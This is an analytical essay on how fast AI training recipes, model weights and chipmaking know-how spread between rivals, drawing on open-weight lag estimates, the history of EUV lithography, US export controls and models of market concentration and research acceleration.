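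Replication was slower in an earlier case from biology. Google DeepMind presented its protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold 2, at the end of 2020 but at first only outlined its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI puts its average accuracy score in a standard competition at 80.3%, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. DeepMind published its full method on the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. The missing details may explain the gap, but RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much computing power.

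### How quickly other industries leak

Products in older industries were also fairly easy to imitate. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield summarises a 1981 study he wrote with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product legally cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. The data came from actual imitations for 34 of the products, and from the innovating firms' detailed estimates for the other 14, which nobody had yet imitated.

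Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original had cost. For roughly one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. In many of those cases, the innovator had built up know-how through long experience and had not disclosed it in any patent. Such know-how resembles the tacit knowledge in a training recipe, which a rival may have to pay to develop again even after reading every paper.

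In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

These results suggest why a lead can be much shorter than the time a rival needs to copy. Suppose that an innovator takes D months to develop a product, that a rival starts s months after the innovator, and that the rival needs 70% as long. The innovator's lead is then

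s + 0.7D − D = s − 0.3D

If development takes 24 months and the rival starts when the product goes on sale, the developer's lead is about 17 months. If the rival hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once, the lead shrinks to about 8 months. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from two studies and assumes a very alert rival. But it suggests that a developer can lose more of its lead by letting a rival know what it is working on than by letting the rival examine the finished product.

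Mansfield's figures are old, and they describe firms that had to build factories as well as learn methods. An AI developer that already has enough computing power can start on a new method within days. But Mansfield counted an imitation only once it reached the market, whereas a newspaper may call a reasoning model a successful copy of o1 even if it can't yet match o1.

### The measured lead

Outsiders cannot observe when one company learns another's training recipe, so researchers compare the release dates of models that score equally well on benchmarks. They usually compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

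In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on a common scale. He counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. The gap keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

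Epoch AI builds its own index, which it calls the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many separate tests. It assumes that a model with capability C will score about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. By fitting C, D and a to all the known scores at once, Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link their results.

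For cybersecurity, Epoch AI applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen tests. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, the programs or inputs that use a flaw to attack a system. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports the comparison for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the highest score. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests and compares release dates, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

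The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can.

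| What the tests cover | Who measured, and when | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
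| Cybersecurity | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The choice of test can change the estimated lag by months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from Artificial Analysis to match DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis averaged four other tests and found that V3 nearly equalled GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. A one-month difference between two rows of the table therefore means little.

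The cybersecurity gap is probably wider than the general one, since both organisations that measured it got higher figures. Part of the difference may arise because Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, while Epoch's cyber index also includes the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch found that model about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared, and a jump like that widens the gap until others catch up.

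Catching up took less time than some people expected. In May 2026, Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could build complete exploits by itself, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could do so too. Their finding doesn't contradict Epoch's longer estimate, because two models can share an ability without being equally good at it. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

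All these figures compare released models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they haven't released. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. The followers may also have finished their models before releasing them, so outsiders can't tell how much longer the private lead is. The public gap matters more to customers, but the private lead could matter a great deal to a developer that uses its best model to speed up its own research.

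The time a follower takes to catch up is a clue to how it did so, but not proof. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a rival's whole method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched, so Moonshot must have had most of the recipe before it could examine that model. It could have improved an existing model in that time, but it could hardly have trained one from scratch.

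Lambert draws a similar distinction in Interconnects. He sees R1 as the work of a Chinese developer that switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies, and Kimi K3 as the product of scaling up data, algorithms and other things developers already understood. In K3's case there may have been no single secret to learn. He thinks K3 narrowed the gap to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from the 6 to 9 that people had been debating.

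### Why some rich companies still lag

If recipes spread freely, a company with enough money should be able to match the leaders. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier. Moonshot, a much smaller company, was about three months ahead of Amazon.

This is some of the better evidence that good recipes are hard to obtain, but there are other possible explanations. Amazon may have used only a little of its computing power on Ergo, or may keep a better model for itself. It is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had more to lose than Moonshot by distilling Claude without permission. Epoch AI gives xAI as a second example, whose Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the computing power that went into them. Nearby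 companies that hire from the same pool of engineers evidently don't all end up with equally good methods.

Scale explains part of this. Some methods save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs, and Epoch gives the transformer as an example. If a method cuts the computing power needed for a small run by half and for a very large one by nine tenths, a small developer that steals it saves half, while the company that invented it saves far more on its own larger runs. A leak of such a method therefore helps another rich company more than it helps a poor one.

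A developer also can't tell from a small experiment whether an idea will keep working at a larger scale, and testing it at that scale is expensive. Epoch reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. An experiment can cost millions of dollars and produce a conclusion as short as "this stops helping above a certain size", and anyone who overhears it can skip the test. But MiniMax and Z.AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have less need for these experiments if the leading developers' results were reaching them in full.

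Epoch AI concludes that copying methods wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and that distillation would shrink that disadvantage several-fold at most. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Tang Jie of Z.AI said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening", but measurements since then don't clearly show this. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. Most later estimates for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are near the lower end of that range.

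In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects closed developers to have an advantage where they can continually train a model on feedback from its users. A rival could learn the method from one conversation with a former employee, but it would still need millions of people using its model for difficult work every day. A company that releases its weights doesn't see what most of its users do.

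## Why hardware know-how is harder to copy

AI training methods have mostly reached rivals within months, but the know-how for making advanced chips spreads over years. The machines that print the finest circuits still come from a single Dutch company, ASML. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because much of the knowledge is tacit. Documents don't convey it, and a chipmaker has to apply it again to every chip.

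### Learning to build a laser

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it eighteen months earlier. The laser cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. The Canadians published papers about it and let visitors look around their laboratory.

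In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who changed jobs. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

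Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist spotted this thanks to his earlier experience. The precise shape of the electrodes, on the other hand, mattered less than people thought. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

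Some of what Collins observed was ordinary secrecy. Scientists admitted they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else, and one of the Canadians said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for a reader to repeat it. But fuller instructions didn't remove the need for contact. When a later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, an American laboratory still began by phoning its authors, and then changed its electrode material.

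Tacit knowledge didn't stop independent invention either. A British laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version of the laser at most six months after the Canadians did.

### A thousand steps

Making an advanced chip can take around 1,000 steps, in which machines print patterns, etch them and add thin layers of material. Suppose that a mistake at any step ruins the chip and that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. If each step succeeds with probability p, the share of good chips, called the yield, is

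Y = p¹⁰⁰⁰

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work. At 99.9%, about 37% work, and each working chip costs about two and a half times as much, because the factory spends as much on a failed chip as on a working one. At 99%, only about 4 chips in 100,000 work.

A few weak steps can do most of the damage. Imagine a rival that matches the best factory at 990 steps but succeeds only 90% of the time at the other ten. Its yield is

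0.9999⁹⁹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 32%

A company could steal nearly all of a chipmaking process and still end up with an expensive failure. It might also struggle to find the weak steps, because some faults show up only when somebody tests the finished chip.

Real factories do better than this simple model implies because they inspect chips along the way and can sell some imperfect ones as slower versions. But they learn slowly. An advanced chip typically spends about three months in production, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to see the full effect. A factory with more customers gets more evidence from each production cycle, which helps TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

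Errors don't build up in this way when someone copies model weights. The computer calculates a short code from the original file and another from the copy, and if the codes differ, it copies the damaged part again. After a thousand successive copies, the file is still identical to the original, and the people copying it don't need to know anything about AI.

### Suppliers, servicing and borders

The finest circuits require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors that take months to make then focus it. The most advanced machines weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus.

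*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A rival with a full set of ASML's drawings would still have to find companies able to make the parts. Some of ASML's suppliers have tacit knowledge of their own, notably Carl Zeiss, the German firm that supplies the optics. Teece would call such suppliers complementary assets, but a copier needs them to build the machine at all, not only to profit from it.

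ASML's machines also need spare parts and expert maintenance for as long as they run. ASML can withhold these from a customer, or its government can order it to. A thief who has copied a weight file can use it without the developer's help.

The United States and its allies have restricted what China can buy, so China's difficulties may not be due to missing know-how alone. Companies that face no such restrictions are a fairer test of how hard the know-how is to copy. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines in Japan, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market. Intel and Samsung can buy ASML's machines, but TSMC still owns most of the world's leading-edge factories. This suggests that the know-how would be a serious obstacle even without export controls.

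Physical goods are also easier to keep track of. ASML can state that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and a 180-ton machine is hard to smuggle. A developer can't be nearly as sure that nobody has copied its weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

### Chip secrets that got out

Hardware secrets do leak. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names. Two people familiar with the project said that reverse engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge.

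The law gave ASML little protection. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former employees.

The project's managers seem to have understood that drawings weren't enough. They bought parts from old ASML machines on the second-hand market and had about 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together. A camera over each desk recorded the work, and anyone who successfully reassembled a component received a bonus. This looks like an attempt to rebuild tacit knowledge through practice and record as much of it as possible.

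The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but fell well short of ASML's machines, largely because the team couldn't get optics as good as Zeiss's. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made theirs many times larger to increase its power. The prototype still hadn't made a working chip in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

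The Chinese government wants a domestic EUV machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Building EUV machines at commercial scale is much harder than making a few working chips, and Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will do it. ASML built a prototype in 2001 and didn't reach commercial chips until 2019.

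Mansfield's old figures suggest a similar date. On average, his imitators took about 70% as long as the innovators. If China took 70% of ASML's 18 years, counting from early 2025, it would reach commercial production in late 2037. The comparison is rough because none of Mansfield's products was nearly as complex as an EUV machine, and China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works. Still, a forecast of commercial production before 2030 would need strong evidence.

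The light source is one sign of how much work remains. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt EUV source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, because a dim source prints too few chips per hour to be profitable. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) put the start-up's system three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to be solved.

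China has got further with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which make less advanced chips. A Shanghai company has begun mass-producing an advanced type called immersion DUV, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Only weeks earlier, Low and colleagues had suggested the mid-2030s as the starting point for forecasts of Chinese immersion DUV. But their date was for commercial-scale production, and James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130.

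A different kind of leak has helped China more so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei, which is under American sanctions, used another Chinese company as a front to order chips from TSMC. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. RAND estimated that together they had roughly the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips, far more than even the highest estimates for smuggled chips.

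Those dies may account for much of China's home-designed AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 older 910B chips by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so these chips needed about 2.4 million dies. TSMC could in principle have supplied them all, though Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, made some.

Huawei got a large stock of chips this way, but it didn't learn how to make them, so it will have to find another source when they run out.

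### Tacit skill in AI training

AI developers have tacit knowledge too. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, point out that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that much depends on how fast the chips exchange data and how well software coordinates them. Keeping so many chips working together is difficult for the same reason that chipmaking is. If each of 20,000 chips has a 99.99% chance of getting through a day without a fault, the chance that all of them do is

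0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

The team should therefore expect something to break on most days.

A broken chip is easy to replace once somebody has found it, but working out why a model has stopped improving is harder. The cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data, or a setting the team chose weeks earlier. Engineers learn to tell these apart largely by seeing other runs fail, and a new employer can hire them but can't copy their knowledge like a file. This may be one reason Amazon's Ergo model trails Moonshot's, even though Amazon owns far more data centres.

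But a fault does less harm in training than in a chip factory, where the chipmaker often can't undo a bad etch. An AI developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, so a crash normally loses only the work done since the last save.

An AI developer also needs its engineers' skill for a shorter time than a chipmaker does, only until the model is finished. After that, anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough chips can run it, including people who could never have trained it. TSMC needs its engineers' skill for every batch it makes, so stealing a finished chip doesn't enable a rival to make more.

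Skill in training large models is also more widespread. Several American and Chinese companies can train models only months behind the best. If running a large training cluster were as hard to learn as building an EUV machine, DeepSeek probably could not have released R1 within 130 days of OpenAI's o1.

### From weights to EUV machines

The table ranks four kinds of secret by how easily a rival could copy the capability once it had the information. Ranking them by how hard the information is to steal would give a different order, because a terabyte of weights is harder to take out of a company than an idea that fits in a sentence.

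| Secret | What the copier still needs | How long copying takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run the model | As long as the file transfer |
| Training recipe | Data, engineers and computing power for training | Months, judging by o1 and R1 |
| Chip manufacturing process | Specialised machines, materials and many production runs | Years |
| EUV machine | All of its specialised parts and the skill to assemble them | Probably more than a decade for commercial production |

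Model weights are the easiest to copy because the copier doesn't have to redo any of the developer's work. Someone who learns a training recipe still has to train a model, and may have to adapt the recipe to different data and chips. But they only have to train it successfully once, and can then copy it for free. A chipmaker has to repeat its manufacturing process for every chip, and depends on machines it can't make itself.

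EUV machines are the hardest to copy because a rival would need to reproduce the skills of many suppliers as well as ASML's own. A rival that learned everything Zeiss knows about mirrors would still lack a good enough light source.

Some parts of a training recipe are easier to copy than others. DeepSeek's formula for comparing a group of attempts is almost as easy to copy as a file, because a competent programmer can implement it from the paper. Experience of running 100,000 chips at once is harder to copy, more like a manufacturing process. Documents about chips, like those Linwei Ding took from Google, are easy to copy but of little use without a factory.

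China's position fits this ranking. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia, both in chip performance and in the total computing power it produces, and will probably stay so until 2030. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because Chinese developers can also train on American chips they have bought or rented, and because export controls widen the gap in chips. But these complications probably don't explain all of such a large difference.

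### Why governments concentrate on chips

Governments can do more about the lower half of the table than the upper half. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule tightened the controls on chips.

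The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access was meant to close a gap in US export controls. A company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without moving it across a border. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export. A data centre abroad could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that required a licence to ship to China.

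Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers customers based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's score, the bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

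989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than frontier training uses. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. It cited the risk that chips would end up in China.

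The rule still depends on knowing where a customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters, and Huawei's order from TSMC shows how well a front company can hide that. But a customer training a frontier model must rent thousands of chips for weeks, and a data centre operator is more likely to question that than a chatbot provider is to question another account.

If the controls do keep foreign chips out, Chinese developers will rely more on Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output would be roughly 25 times that of Huawei's.

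Huawei has ways to make up for weaker chips, such as wiring thousands of them into one system. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but doesn't expect to do this in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia reportedly will. In its longer report, Epoch AI finds that the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. So even if SMIC learned to make better processors, Huawei would still have to wait for China's memory makers.

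Outsiders can also check hardware in ways they can't check software. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used figures for Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

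Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and one site is weak evidence of a country's total computing power.

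## What copying means for how many developers hold frontier capability

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model. It then earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a rival offers something equally good and competition wipes out the profit. A lead of L months recovers this share of the training cost:

200L / 1,000 = L/5

The developer needs five months to break even. A three-month lead, roughly the current gap between the best closed and open-weight models, recovers only 60% of the cost. These assumptions are probably too pessimistic, because under them nobody would train the model, yet developers keep spending more.

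### After a rival catches up

A developer doesn't lose all its customers at once when rivals catch up. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper on the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found that the leading developers' models were nearly equal in November 2024. Users comparing two answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's only about 58% of the time, yet OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue.

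Prices also take time to fall. In the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's updates cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%, or about 12% a month. If the leader's profit shrank at that rate once the rival caught up, the leader would earn another $467 million in the next three months and recover its training cost. But profit can shrink faster than price, because a small price cut can erase a thin margin.

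The rival has costs too, including computing power. Suppose it spends $300 million on its copy, and the leader releases a better model six months after the first. The rival then has three months to sell its copy before it is out of date. The table shows what each company earns in three cases.

| After the rival catches up | Leader's income over six months | Rival's income over three months |
|---|---|---|
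| The price falls at once to the cost of running the model | $600 million | Nothing |
| The rival takes half the customers, and profit per customer halves | $750 million | $150 million |
| The rival takes a fifth of the customers at half the profit each, and the leader keeps its price | $1,080 million | $60 million |

The leader recovers its $1 billion only if most customers stay, and the rival never recovers its $300 million. Copying would be worthwhile if it were much cheaper, if the copy sold for longer, or if the rival had some other reason to release the copy, as Meta had for releasing Llama. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without undercutting its own sales.

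In the first case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this in late 2024. By Dylan Patel's figures, Anthropic's margin on running its models rose a good deal in 2025, so at least one developer is no longer in that position.

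### A few developers pull away

If rivals could learn little from the answers of the leaders' models or from their former staff, the leaders would stay ahead for longer and could spend the extra income on the next model. A few developers might then pull away from everyone else.

High training costs could also limit the number of frontier developers, even without secrecy. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. For example, a market that yields $6 billion a year after running costs could support six developers that each spend $1 billion a year on training. If that cost rose to $3 billion each and the market didn't grow, it could support only two. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

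They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of fierce competition and heavy losses left one or a few survivors. The comparison is imperfect, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But some consolidation had already begun. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection AI's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

Until then, however, leads had not lasted. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

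### Many developers sit just behind the frontier

Elon Musk's xAI had a model in third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. The models on public sale still fit that view fairly well, since several American and Chinese developers are within months of each other.

This can continue only if the followers have enough chips, the leaders keep selling their best models, and somebody keeps paying to train frontier models. If copying held the leaders' income below their training costs, they would probably spend less, and the followers would soon have less to copy.

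A count of developers near the frontier can also overstate how many could advance it on their own. If ten companies rely on answers from two others' models, only those two may be able to do so. The other ten still give customers a choice and keep prices down, but their progress would slow if the two stopped selling access to their models.

### Leaders hold their best models back

A developer can prevent distillation completely by not selling the model. If enough leading developers did this, the fear of copying would concentrate frontier capability among fewer developers, even though copying was easy.

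In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. The security reason is credible, because Mozilla used its access to fix an unusual number of bugs in Firefox. But the restriction also had commercial effects, whether or not Anthropic wanted them. Fewer accounts could query the model, so rivals had less opportunity to distil it, and the selected organisations had a tool that their competitors couldn't buy. Korinek and Vipra had raised the same concern about early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI gave to companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley.

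The timing of a general release gives some idea of why a developer held a model back. A developer worried about hacking should release the model once its safeguards are ready or defenders have had time to prepare, while one worried about copying would do better to wait until a rival has caught up anyway. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale after about two months, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That fits a worry about hacking better. Within weeks, though, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to wait longer next time.

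Alibaba has held back less. It published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but didn't release those of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Keeping the weights closed stops other companies from retraining the model as Cursor retrained Kimi, but doesn't stop anyone who can buy the model's answers from distilling it.

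Alibaba may want to sell access. The decision also fits Korinek and Vipra's explanation for why Meta published Llama's weights. They argue that the first Llama was clearly behind the frontier, and that Meta could only matter in the market by giving it away. By that reasoning, companies will stop publishing weights as they catch up. Moonshot is a counterexample so far, since it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model.

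Withholding a model can be expensive if a rival is working independently. Suppose the rival will match the $1 billion model five months after its developer finishes it. The developer earns $1 billion if it starts selling immediately, but only $200 million if it waits four months. Waiting costs much less if the rival needs the model's answers to copy, because the rival can't start until the model is released and the delay doesn't shorten the developer's lead. A developer that expects independent competition therefore needs a good use for the model while withholding it.

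### How a private lead could compound

The most valuable use of an in-house model may be AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones and extends its lead. While a model stays in-house, rivals can't distil it or use it for their own research.

Developers report large gains from using AI in their own work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a self-reported productivity gain of around four times, according to METR (2026). METR's own survey found a gain of about two times, and both organizations urged great caution about these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. But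 a day of an agent's effort isn't necessarily worth a day of a researcher's. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Faster research makes a given lead more valuable, but doesn't necessarily make it longer. Suppose a developer's methods double in efficiency every six months. A rival three months behind then needs about 1.4 times as much computing power to get the same result. If AI shortens the doubling time to three months, that rival needs twice as much computing power. But if the rival gets the same help from AI when it reaches the same capability, its research speeds up in the same way three months later, and it stays three months behind.

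The delay itself grows only if the leader has something the rival still lacks at that point, such as more computing power. Withholding the model would also lengthen the delay if the rival had been relying on its answers to keep up.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the acceleration would sustain itself without more people or chips. In simplified notation, their condition is

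a + bc > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when existing methods are 1% more efficient, not counting help from better AI. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. Methods that are 1% better raise the AI's capability by c percent, and 1% more capability raises the pace of improvement by b percent, so the total effect is a + bc. With made-up values of a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If b doubles to 1.6, the total is 1.2, and growth keeps accelerating.

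They estimate from real data that a self-sustaining acceleration would require a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, which is too low. But they think the figure has been rising, and their data are thin.

### Why it might not

A shortage of other inputs can limit even a strong feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point to human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments. If agents design ten times as many experiments but the company has enough chips to run only twice as many, most of the experiments have to wait.

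A shortage of chips also makes some ideas less useful, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that past estimates of progress include gains that appeared only because companies were building bigger data centres. If AI improved the methods while the supply of chips stayed the same, those gains would be smaller. Davidson guesses this correction is modest, given how companies probably measure their progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

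Dangerous models are also awkward to use in-house. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the affected research used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the work continued, but with less help from the best one.

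Keeping a model private doesn't stop other kinds of leaks. An engineer who used it can tell a new employer how it sped up the work, and a rival may find the same methods with its own models.

### The evidence from pretraining loss

The best public data on a possible acceleration came from OpenAI in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

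*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI also included an unreleased model, which the paper leaves out of this calculation. That model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so OpenAI evidently had a better model in-house than it was selling, at least by this measure.

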